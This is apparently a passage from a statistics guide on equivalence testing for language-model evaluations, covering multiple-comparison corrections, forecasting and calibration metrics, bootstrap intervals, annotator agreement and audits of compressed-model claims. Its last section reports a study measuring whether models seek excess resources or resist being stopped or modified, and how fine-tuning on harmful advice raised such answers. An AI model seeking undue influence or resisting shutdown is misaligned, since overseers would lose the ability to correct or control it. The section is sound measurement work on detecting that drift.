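A correction for multiple tests depends on its family, the set of comparisons it covers. An evaluator who can change the family after seeing the p-values can usually make a favoured result significant by moving it into a smaller family. Kotawala therefore declares families before looking at the p-values and reports two of them. A leaderboard of ten models has nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking but 45 between all pairs, and the choice of family depends on whether readers will use the table to compare neighbours or any two models.

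It is useful to group tests that support the same claim or decision into one family. Suppose the evaluator runs the five prompt variants on four benchmarks, making 20 tests. If the report will list which variants are safe on which benchmarks, and one team will act on the whole list, all 20 tests belong in one family. If four teams each use one benchmark and make separate decisions, four families of five are reasonable, though the chance of an error somewhere in the report can then be as high as 20%. If the only claim is that no variant matters on any benchmark, each of the 20 tests must pass at the 5% level.

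Splitting the tests into separate families can leave a large overall risk of false positives. Rao and Callison-Burch treat the 27 comparisons for each decision model in each experimental condition as a family. Two decision models and four conditions give eight families, each with its own 5% allowance for error. This suits a reader interested in one decision model under one condition, but not someone who searches all eight families for the most striking result.

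Before the run, the evaluator should write down the family of tests, including the conditions, benchmarks, metrics and margins, and state whether the goal is to make claims about individual conditions or one claim about all of them. If one comparison is the main question, the evaluator can test it at the full 5% level and treat the rest as secondary. Liu and colleagues do this by naming one main measure for each question, although they acknowledge that they chose one of those measures after the analysis.

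An evaluator who runs both a difference test and an equivalence test on each of five variants can divide the 0.05 significance threshold by five, even though there are ten tests. A true difference cannot be both zero and at least as large as the margin, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true for each variant, and at most five are true overall. Using a threshold of 0.01 for all ten tests therefore keeps the chance of any false rejection to at most 5%.

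### When a few false claims are acceptable

When the familywise error rate is controlled, even one false claim among a hundred counts as a failure of the whole analysis. This standard is appropriate when each claim may lead directly to a high-stakes decision, such as releasing a model in a particular language. It can be too strict for exploratory work, such as screening 200 prompt templates to find candidates for further testing.

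The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among the claims made, counted as zero if no claims are made. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published a simple way to control it. The evaluator finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, then counts the conditions with the *k* smallest p-values as equivalent. For the five prompt variants, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and the same four variants pass as under Holm's rule.

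The two methods can give different results when an early p-value narrowly misses Holm's threshold. If D's p-value were 0.0130, Holm's rule would accept only C, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method would still accept C, D, B and E. But the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee applies only to the accepted list as a whole. If the screening accepted 100 of the 200 templates, the method would allow about five false entries on average, and the evaluator would not know which ones they were. Each shortlisted template would therefore need a fresh test before anyone relied on it individually.

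*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) used both methods to test whether a model's repeated answers to a prompt are more alike than answers from different people, across 299 combinations of 23 models and 13 languages. Holm's rule starts at a threshold of 0.00017 for that many tests, yet 271 of the differences remained significant. The effects were so large that the stricter method removed few significant results. These were difference tests, so they don't show that the other 28 combinations match human variety. If all 299 were tested for equivalence at Bonferroni's threshold, each test would need about 2.8 times as many items as it would on its own.

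Sharing a baseline is more of a problem for the Benjamini–Hochberg method than for Holm's rule. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence, in which results tend to err in the same direction. With equivalence tests, dependence can be negative. Suppose B might be too much worse than the baseline A, and C might be too much better. If A scores low by chance, B's test becomes easier to pass and C's becomes harder. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence but has stricter thresholds. For the five variants, it would accept only C and D, no more than Bonferroni would.

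An evaluator can also abuse the Benjamini–Hochberg method by adding easy comparisons. Suppose a variant has a p-value of 0.04, the second smallest of five, so it misses its threshold of 0.02. If the evaluator adds 20 trivial rewordings, such as an extra space, and they all pass easily, the variant's p-value becomes the 22nd smallest of 25. Its threshold rises to 0.044, and it passes. Under Holm's rule, the threshold would stay at 0.0125, because the rule divides the significance level by the number of conditions that have not yet passed, which is still four.

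## How are forecasting scores, calibration and ratings tested?

Some evaluations score probabilities or ratings instead of marking answers right or wrong, and others use a metric that describes a whole set of answers. TOST works for all of these, but how to calculate the standard error depends on whether the metric is an average of per-item scores.

### The Brier score

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared gap between the probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

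Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A run's score is the mean over its questions, so paired TOST applies directly.

Suppose a model forecasts 200 events under two prompts, and the evaluator sets an equivalence margin of ±0.02. The average score is 0.004 worse under the second prompt, and the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.09. The standard error is 0.09/√200 = 0.0064, and the 90% interval runs from −0.0065 to +0.0145. This is within the margin, so the scores are equivalent at that margin. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 under each prompt, the standard error would be 0.02. The interval would then run from −0.029 to +0.037, which extends beyond the margin, so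 the result would be inconclusive.

Pairing helps because luck in how events turn out affects both forecasts. The difference between two scores on one question is

(*f*<sub>B</sub> − *o*)² − (*f*<sub>A</sub> − *o*)² = (*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>)(*f*<sub>B</sub> + *f*<sub>A</sub> − 2*o*)

Suppose the model forecasts an event at 80% under prompt A and 75% under prompt B. Whether the event happens changes each score by 0.5 or more, but it changes the difference between the scores by only 0.1, from +0.02 if the event happens to −0.08 if it does not.

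Whether 0.02 is a small difference depends on the claim. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so a margin of 0.02 is larger than a year of progress. That margin may be good enough for checking that a new prompt has done no serious damage, but it is too wide for claiming that a model matches the best human forecasters. At a margin of 0.01, the example above would fail, and reaching 80% power would take about 690 questions.

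Forecasting questions also often come in clusters. Five questions about one election may all depend on the same unexpected event, and a prompt that makes the model overconfident about the election affects all five. If the 200 questions covered 40 events with five questions each, and the differences had an intra-cluster correlation of 0.4, the 90% interval would widen to [−0.013, +0.021], and its upper end would exceed the 0.02 margin.

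### Twelve models against 925 people

An early equivalence test in this field shows that a few dozen questions can establish little. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve language models to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a public tournament that ran on the forecasting site Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. They queried each model three times per question and took the median of all the answers as the forecast of the "LLM crowd". They compared this with the median forecast of the tournament's 925 human participants, recorded at about the same time.

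The model crowd had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19. The preregistered test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.85. This did not show that the crowds were equally accurate, so Schoenegger and colleagues added an equivalence test that they had not preregistered. They set the margin at half a standard deviation, a conventional "medium" effect, which was 0.081 here. The two one-sided tests rejected differences at least that large in either direction, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.040.

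They describe this margin as quite wide. It is wider than the 0.06 gap between the human crowd and a forecaster who always answers 50%, so with enough questions, someone who knew nothing about the events could have passed as equivalent to the human crowd. The 90% interval, reconstructed from the test statistics, runs from 0.06 better than the humans to 0.08 worse.

The test treated the two crowds as independent samples, although they had forecast the same questions. A paired analysis would probably have given a narrower interval. If the two crowds' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would still have extended to a score about 0.06 worse, which is no better than always forecasting 50%. The unpaired test would have needed about 1,080 questions to reach 80% power with a margin of 0.02.

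The comparisons between individual models were just as imprecise. GPT-4 scored 0.15 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.25, which is the score for always answering 50%. Yet with 31 questions, the study found no significant difference between them after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the abstract of the journal version, Schoenegger and colleagues don't mention the margin and call the model crowd "statistically indistinguishable from the human crowd", a description that would also fit GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

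In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 saw the human median and revised their forecasts. For both models, the revised forecasts were significantly less accurate than a simple average of the model's first forecast and the human median. GPT-4's revised forecasts scored 0.14, and the average scored 0.13 (p = 0.011). This test was paired, so it could detect a much smaller difference. But it treated three runs on each of 31 questions as 93 independent pairs. If the three runs on each question had been perfectly correlated, the p-value would have been about 0.15.

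### Where the comparison with human forecasters stands

Models have improved greatly since then, but claims that they match expert forecasters still rest mostly on difference tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

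These p-values do not show how far behind the systems might be, and the announcement gives no margin. A one-sided p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a shortfall of about 1.1 standard errors, which is weak evidence that DeepMind's system was worse. An interval for the difference in Brier score would let readers judge the claim of parity.

The human forecasts are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections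 are reasonable. An equivalence test on the same data would not resolve them, because its standard error accounts for chance variation in the questions but not for a change in how well humans would forecast today. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Each season, Metaculus has ten professional forecasters and a large field of bots answer the same new questions, which avoids the problem of an old baseline. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that two teams gave to the actual outcome. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). Wilson concludes only that the sample cannot confirm that the professionals were ahead.

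Those two figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives a 90% interval from 5.5 points behind the professionals to 5.0 points ahead. If the bots were 5.5 points behind, the professionals would typically have given 53% to an outcome that the bots gave 50%. Anyone who considers that gap negligible can call the teams equivalent. The result applies only to the selected team of bots, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

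In the last quarter of 2024, the professionals' lead of 8.9 points was not significant. Treating that result as parity would have been a mistake, because the professionals won significantly in the quarter before and in the two quarters after. The bots' deficit has since shrunk from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, so the case for near-parity is much stronger now. Wilson (2026) made that case for the spring season in the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

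### Calibration error

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In the tournament study, Falcon-180B had the best calibration, but its Brier score of 0.21 was worse than GPT-4's 0.15. Evaluators who care about calibration therefore measure it separately.

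The usual metric is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin, the evaluator compares the average confidence *c<sub>k</sub>* with the share of answers that are right, *a<sub>k</sub>*, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers *n<sub>k</sub>*:

ECE = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*) |*c<sub>k</sub>* − *a<sub>k</sub>*|

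Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a mean of per-item scores, because a single answer has no calibration gap. It is also biased upwards, because chance makes the share of right answers in a bin too high or too low. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 200 forecasts fall evenly into ten bins would have an average ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 forecasts, it would be about 0.02.

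This bias can remain after the evaluator subtracts one condition's ECE from the other's, because it is largest for a well-calibrated condition. It can therefore hide a real loss of calibration. Suppose a bin holds 20 answers, each with a confidence of 75%. If the model is right 75% of the time, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.076 between confidence and observed accuracy. If it is right only 70% of the time, the true gap is 0.05, but the average observed gap is 0.089. The real difference of 0.05 therefore shows up as 0.013, which would fit inside a margin of 0.02. Even with 200 answers in the bin, it shows up as only 0.027.

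Wider bins and more items reduce the bias. It also shrinks when a model is badly overconfident, because chance then rarely reverses the sign of a bin's gap between confidence and accuracy. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) reports an extreme case on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Llama 3.3 70B placed 149 of 197 predictions in the top confidence bin and got only 41% of those right. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and paired TOST on per-item values works again.

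This link with accuracy makes a change in ECE harder to interpret. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with and without a reasoning step on trivia questions. Reasoning raised accuracy from 46.0% to 61.6% and cut ECE from 0.425 to 0.259. After one of the paper's adjustments for accuracy, the figures were 0.295 without reasoning and 0.328 with it, so the ranking reversed. An evaluator who claims that calibration is unchanged should therefore report accuracy too.

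### The paired bootstrap

For metrics like ECE, which have no simple standard error, the evaluator can use the paired bootstrap:

1. Draw *n* items at random from the *n* in the evaluation, with replacement, and keep both conditions' results for each item drawn.
2. Recompute the whole metric for each condition on this sample, and subtract.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences as the 90% interval, and declare equivalence if it lies inside the margin.

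Drawing the same items for both conditions preserves the benefit of pairing. If the questions are related, the evaluator should draw whole clusters. The evaluator should also fix the bins in advance, as part of the metric's definition.

The bootstrap needs enough items to represent the population. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often plain 95% bootstrap intervals contain the true value. For right-or-wrong scores, they contained it only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On data from real evaluations, the figures were 83% and 96%. For ratings on a scale, they were 91% and 95%, because ratings take more values, so samples with no variation are rarer.

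The bootstrap does not remove the upward bias in ECE. Each resample contains duplicate items, which make its bins noisier and tend to raise its ECE further. A simulation in which the true difference equals the margin, like the one used to plan the number of items, will show whether the test still keeps its 5% error rate.

### An audit of truncated probabilities

Companies that sell access to models often reveal the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens (words or parts of words) at each step, out of a vocabulary of 200,000 or more. Researchers use these probabilities to measure a model's confidence. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether the missing probabilities affect such measurements on four-option multiple-choice questions.

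The audit begins with algebra. The evaluator measures confidence as the chosen answer's share of the total probability of the four options. Let that total be *S*, let *p* be the probability of the chosen answer, and suppose that truncation removes options with a combined probability of *M*. The confidence then rises by

*p*/(*S* − *M*) − *p*/*S* = [*p*/(*S* − *M*)] × *M*/*S* ≤ *M*/*S*

because *p* can be no larger than the probability that remains. If the missing options hold 0.1% of the total, confidence rises by at most 0.1 points. If all four options are among the tokens revealed, it does not change at all.

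In four models that the auditors ran on their own hardware, truncation changed expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 0.00006, and the paired bootstrap showed equivalence at a margin of 0.02. Sneiderman, who appears to describe the same experiments, found that ECE stayed flat as the number of top tokens included rose from five to about 99,000.

When differences are this close to zero, their bootstrap standard error is also close to zero. By itself that would be a warning sign, as with 50 questions and no disagreements, but here the algebra gives a reason to expect the same result on other multiple-choice questions. That reason does not apply to open-ended text, where Sneiderman found that about one token in five loses more than 1% of its probability at the 20-token limit.

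The audit then compared Brier scores for three other pairs of measurement conditions, including one pair that differed in temperature. With the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and a preregistered margin of 0.015, all three comparisons were inconclusive. The interval for the temperature change excluded zero, so the audit showed which setting scored better but not whether the difference was negligible. Inconclusive results are unsurprising with so few questions. If the per-question differences had a standard deviation of 0.09, as in the earlier example, the test would have about 52% power even with no true difference, and reaching 80% would take about 310 questions.

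The formula used to compute confidence had a much larger effect, though researchers may hardly notice that they are choosing one. When an answer has several tokens, they have to combine the tokens' probabilities into one confidence score, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. Switching between five such formulas changed ECE by 0.15 to 0.29, at least seven times the margin for truncation.

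### Ratings by people and AI judges

A mean rating is an average, so paired TOST can test it if the analysis uses the right unit. When 11 people each rate two models on 30 prompts, the 660 ratings are not independent, because some people are harsher than others and some prompts are harder to satisfy. If every person rates both models on every prompt, these effects cancel in the difference between the models' scores. The same applies to AI judges, but a judge may favour one model's style, and pairing does not remove that bias.

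*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* used this design to compare a small audio-control model with GPT-4o mini. It analysed the ratings with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much the ratings vary by listener and by prompt. The small model scored 0.115 points higher, with a standard error of 0.069, and passed the test at a margin of 0.25.

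However, the regression assumes that the true difference between the two models is the same for every listener and every prompt. One model may be better at "make it warmer" and the other at "bring out the vocals", and the standard error doesn't account for this variation. If the true difference varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.24 rating points, the 90% interval would no longer fit inside the margin. That much variation is plausible, because the prompts' average ratings varied by about twice as much.

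An evaluator can allow for such variation by adding it to the regression or by using a bootstrap that draws whole prompts, keeping all their ratings together. To make a claim about listeners in general, the evaluator must also draw listeners at random, and 11 is a small number to draw from. Having one AI judge repeat its ratings reduces that judge's random variation but doesn't show whether other judges would agree.

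### Agreement between annotators

Researchers who want a model to label data in place of a person may ask whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement among annotators and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Like ECE, alpha describes the whole dataset, so it calls for a paired bootstrap over items.

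*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* replaced one human annotator at a time with GPT-4o mini and tested whether alpha stayed the same. For film ratings, alpha was 0.199 both with and without the model, and the equivalence test gave p = 0.004. For judgements of whether political statements were true, alpha was 0.100 with the model and 0.098 without it, but the test gave p = 0.155. The paper concludes that the model can pass as a human annotator when rating films but not when judging political statements.

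The method is seriously flawed because it runs a t-test on alpha values from 300 bootstrap samples as though each value were a separate observation. Quadrupling the number of bootstrap samples therefore halves the standard error, even with no new labels. The paper reports that the p-values for film ratings tended to fall as the number of samples grew, and interprets this as greater stability. The spread of the bootstrap differences already estimates the standard error, so the researchers should have read the interval directly from the percentiles of those differences.

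The bootstrap samples were also too small for that purpose. Each contained 40 items from a set of 100, and an average over 40 items varies about 1.6 times as much as one over 100. The evaluator should draw as many items as the dataset contains, or rescale the result.

The margin was also a problem because the paper based it on the difference in alpha between two groups of humans, which varied greatly from one repetition to the next. For the political statements, the margin averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030, so it must sometimes have been close to zero. That may explain why a difference of only 0.002 failed the equivalence test, but the failure is inconclusive whatever the cause.

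A control experiment also casts doubt on whether the test measures what it should. Replacing a human's labels for the political statements with random ones gave p = 0.092, which was closer to passing than the real model's result. Each group had 43 annotators. The paper's derivation shows that the effect of replacing one annotator shrinks in proportion to the size of the group, so even a useless annotator hardly changes alpha if the group is large enough. A better test would directly compare how well the model and the human it replaced each agree with the other annotators.

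### The worst cases

An average can stay the same while the worst answers get worse. Comparing the mean score of the worst tenth of answers under each condition can reveal this. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, did this for the toxicity of four models' replies. Two models counted as equivalent only if the 95% bootstrap interval for the difference in their average toxicity fell within one margin, and the interval for the difference in the average of their worst tenth fell within another.

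Zhou set the second margin at 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.10 for the first, because the worst tenth is harder to measure precisely. The wider margin has the same weakness as any margin based on noise, but Zhou fixed both margins before the comparison and found that halving or doubling them didn't change the study's main conclusion.

Measures of the worst cases need far more questions than averages do, because they use only a fraction of them. The worst tenth of a 200-question evaluation is only 20 questions. Pairing also helps less, because the questions with the worst scores under one prompt may not be the same ones under the other, so their difficulty no longer cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

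Zhou's pilot shows that a small sample can mislead. It measured how quickly extreme scores thin out, using only the top 5% of replies. With 2,000 prompts, which left 100 extreme replies per condition, adding noise to a model's input appeared to change this measure by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest effect Zhou considered worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the change was 0.009. Even in the larger run, toxicity scores piled up near their maximum of 1, which made the tails look heavier than they were until Zhou transformed the scale.

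The bootstrap does not work at all for the single worst answer. No resample can contain an answer worse than the worst one observed, and about 63% of resamples include that one, so most give exactly the same value. To show that rare failures have not become more common, an evaluator can instead define a failure in advance, count the failures under each condition, and run the paired tests for right-or-wrong scores.

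## Do published claims of unchanged performance hold up, and what can an unchanged score hide?

Outsiders can rarely check published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. Singh audited 16 such claims and found that none stated a margin in advance or came with question-by-question results. Even a claim that passes an equivalence test covers only the average score under the conditions tested. Individual answers can change in ways that cancel out, and a large change can appear only under a different setting.

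### A survey of 1,707 comparisons

The survey that supplied Singh's discordance rates also shows how often compressed models pass an equivalence test. Each comparison covers one compressed model and its original on one task, such as a single school subject. The comparisons fall into an older group, mostly of amateur compressions, and a newer group of compressions from one company. A question counted only if both models received exactly the same prompt. In 36 further cases the two runs had no questions in common, which the overall scores could not reveal.

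| | Older group | Newer group |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median discordance rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median difference in accuracy, ignoring its sign | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different (McNemar's test) | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Inconclusive | 69.2% | 77.7% |

(The last three rows add up to slightly more than 100% because 11 comparisons showed a significant difference that was also smaller than 2 points.)

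The newer compressions change far fewer answers, yet more of their comparisons are inconclusive. Singh concludes that compression methods have improved but the evidence for equivalence has not. The main reason is probably that the tasks are small. Nearly all of the older comparisons cover one of MMLU's 57 subjects, which average about 250 questions, and most of the newer ones cover one task from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks with about 250 questions each. At the median discordance rates, a comparison needed at least about 930 questions in the older group, or 325 in the newer, to be able to pass at a 2-point margin. With more questions, a model can pass easily, as the same company's 8-bit Llama did when Kübler and colleagues pooled six benchmarks.

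Singh points out that the median discordance rate was about 5.2 times the median difference in accuracy in each group, and infers that old and new methods hide their effects to the same degree. But this ratio also depends on the number of questions. If compression changed 4.8% of answers on a 250-question task without affecting true accuracy, chance alone would produce a median difference of about 0.9 points, which is what the newer group shows. With 10,000 questions, the ratio would be above 30, so the figure of about five is specific to these small comparisons.

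The survey is also not a random sample. The older group includes a model only if somebody submitted both it and its original to a public leaderboard, and the company evaluated its own products in the newer group.

### An audit of 16 claims

For the audit, Singh searched research papers, model descriptions and software companies' documentation for statements that a compressed model matched the original in quality. Seventeen qualified at first, but one was a quotation that an extraction step had composed from a table cell, which left 16.

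Ten of the 16 used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave measured results, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept, but none gave a tolerance chosen beforehand. Three sources published question-by-question results, but not for the benchmarks behind their claims.

Singh then checked whether each evaluation was large enough for an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. He couldn't check five of the claims because they gave too little information or used an unsuitable metric. Two of these five appeared in well-known sources that presented their main evidence only as a chart, without the numbers. Ten of the other 11 evaluations were large enough. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, had 1,838 questions but needed an estimated 2,010.

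The error in Singh's formula described earlier makes these requirements too low. After correction, the ten evaluations are still large enough, even at a margin of 1 point with typical discordance rates. The GPTQ evaluation needs about 2,780 questions. Singh did not classify it as too small, because its 1,838 questions exceeded the requirement at the low end of the plausible range of discordance rates. After correction, even the low end requires about 1,890.

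No source reported its discordance rate, so Singh borrowed rates from the survey. Some were poor matches. For example, the rates for two claims about pruning, which removes weights, came from models that store weights as 4-bit numbers. Singh says the audit is neither a finding that any claim is false nor an estimate of how common the problem is in the field. Even a large enough evaluation could fail the test.

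An earlier version of the audit classified the evaluations behind four claims as too small. Singh had used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, reasoning that a developer who reports a difference of 0.15 points has claimed equivalence within 0.15 points. Singh withdrew that version because a measured difference does not show how large a difference would be acceptable. The final audit therefore gives little reason to think the evaluations were too small. Its stronger finding is that readers had neither a margin to judge them by nor the data to run a paired test.

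Some researchers do state a margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tests whether models do equally well in both languages. Its margin is 10 points, which matches the tolerance it uses to sort puzzles by difficulty. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed the equivalence test, including in a paired test on 900 puzzles, although four showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points. "Equivalent" is correct at that margin, but the label is not enough for a user who cares about a 5-point gap between languages.

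### When gains and losses cancel

In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of these, individual answers had changed between right and wrong. The most extreme case was a 198-question geography test on which both models scored 42.9%. Each model got 34 questions right that the other got wrong, so more than a third of the results had changed. McNemar's test correctly gave a p-value of 1, because there was no sign of a net loss or gain in accuracy.

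Exact ties are unsurprising in small evaluations. If 12 results change on a 250-question task and gains and losses are equally likely, the two scores will be equal 23% of the time. In a larger evaluation, many results can still change without changing the score. Suppose that in the worked example the model had been right on 95 questions only under prompt A and on another 95 only under prompt B. The scores would have been identical and the prompts would have passed the equivalence test, although 190 of 2,000 results had changed.

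Disagreements between models cancelled out more completely when Singh compared two compressed models with each other. Singh compressed four models with GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, and tested them on two benchmarks. Both methods use sample texts to decide how to round the weights, and Singh repeated the compression with five different samples, giving both methods the same texts each time. The typical discordance rate was 12.7 times the difference in accuracy, compared with 3.9 times in the survey, calculated the same way.

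On school maths problems, for example, the two compressed versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3% and 73.7% on average, but GPTQ was 2.2 points ahead with one sample of texts and 2.3 points behind with another. Which method scored higher depended on the sample in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, although the average over five samples was usually more stable. On MMLU, changing the sample moved a method's accuracy by between 1.2 and 6.4 points. An equivalence test on one compressed model is therefore evidence about that model, not about every model that the same method might produce.

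### Do changed answers matter?

Researchers disagree about whether changes that cancel out are a problem. In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta and colleagues proposed counting these changes and argued that accuracy alone can hide large changes in behaviour. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues likewise found in *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) that compressed models usually behave differently from their originals even when they remain as accurate and predict text as well.

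Kübler and colleagues object that answers also change for unimportant reasons. In their tests, rerunning a model or moving it to different hardware or software changed 1.3% to 2.8% of results. They also show that a fixed limit on the discordance rate is a poor test of accuracy loss. The 5% limit they take from Dutta and colleagues would reject the small 8-bit Llama, which showed no loss of accuracy. It would accept the 70-billion-parameter Llama with 8-bit working memory, which had a discordance rate of 4.2% and a small but significant loss.

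They conclude that there is no principled null hypothesis for the discordance rate. But their own reruns suggest the null hypothesis that compression changes no more results than a rerun does. The 8-bit model changed at least three times as many results as any of the harmless alterations did. That is good evidence that compression changed the model's behaviour, though not that it made the model worse.

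The number of changes and their direction are separate questions. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, combine them in a formula:

change in accuracy = discordance rate × (2*f* − 1)

where *f* is the share of changed results that are improvements. For the two prompts, *f* is 90/190, so the change is 9.5% × −0.053, or −0.5 points. If *f* is exactly one half, accuracy stays the same however many results change.

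They tested 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another, and measured how far each version's word probabilities had moved from the original's. Across all versions, those that had moved further tended to score lower, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 for the two models. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither of them significant. In this group, versions that had moved further still had more changed results, but the distance no longer predicted whether a version scored worse.

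The second half of that finding is weaker than it looks because it treats a non-significant result as evidence of no relationship. Nikolić and colleagues defined the "closest" group as one with no significant correlation, and the groups had only 17 and 16 versions. With 17 versions, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to +0.5. They got a similar result when they defined the group by its scores, but a moderate relationship could still exist.

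Repeated sampling can help separate real changes from noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of older and newer models the same 2,000 questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Cacioli classifies the change as reliable on 21% and 28% of questions, respectively, and nearly half of those changes were for the worse. Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics but better in law, psychology and economics. Qwen 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5 in law.

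These percentages are probably too high. Cacioli applies a single estimate of noise to all questions, including the many that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. As a result, a Llama question that goes from five correct answers out of ten to seven counts as reliably changed. If the true chance of success stayed at 50%, a difference at least that large would occur about half the time. But the median shift among the questions classified as changed was much larger, at 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen.

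A single run is a poor way to tell which questions have changed. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the ten-sample results with one run of each model at temperature zero. The single runs showed a changed result on 329 questions, but 25% of these showed no reliable change over ten samples. The single runs also missed 42% of the 425 questions that did change reliably. The different temperatures may explain part of this disagreement.

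Whether changes that cancel out in the total score matter depends on what the developer promises. They don't matter to a user who cares only about the total number of correct answers, but they do matter to a law firm whose model has improved in physics and become worse in law, or to a customer who has checked the old model's answers to particular questions. A claim that answers stay the same needs its own limit on the discordance rate. For the two prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that the wording changes fewer than 10.6% of results. A second run of prompt A would show how much of that is ordinary noise.

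### Checking the test itself

An evaluator who finds no change should check whether the test could have detected one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this with positive controls, which are changes made deliberately to see whether the test detects them. It also includes null comparisons of unchanged models.

The study concerns a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, which can change as a side effect of further training on a narrow topic (fine-tuning). Kaplan used the small models Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly. One set of 30 questions tested whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required, and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six paraphrases, which Kaplan analyzed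 as a cluster. Another 35 questions were harmful requests. An AI classifier labeled each reply as acceptable or not.

For the null comparisons, every version of each model answered all the questions twice. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. Across 40 versions and three sets of questions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 3 of 120 cases, fewer than the six expected by chance, so the intervals were not too narrow. But this check covers only the randomness in the model's replies. Scores for the same model also differed by up to 3 points between servers, which two runs on the same server cannot show.

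For the positive controls, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions, with subtly harmful advice in some share of the answers and correct advice in the rest. Kaplan compared them with a model trained only on correct answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning. When all the advice was harmful, Qwen gave acceptable answers to 84.5% of the self-interest questions, down from 96.6%. The 95% interval for the drop is 8 to 17 points, so the test can detect a change of this kind.

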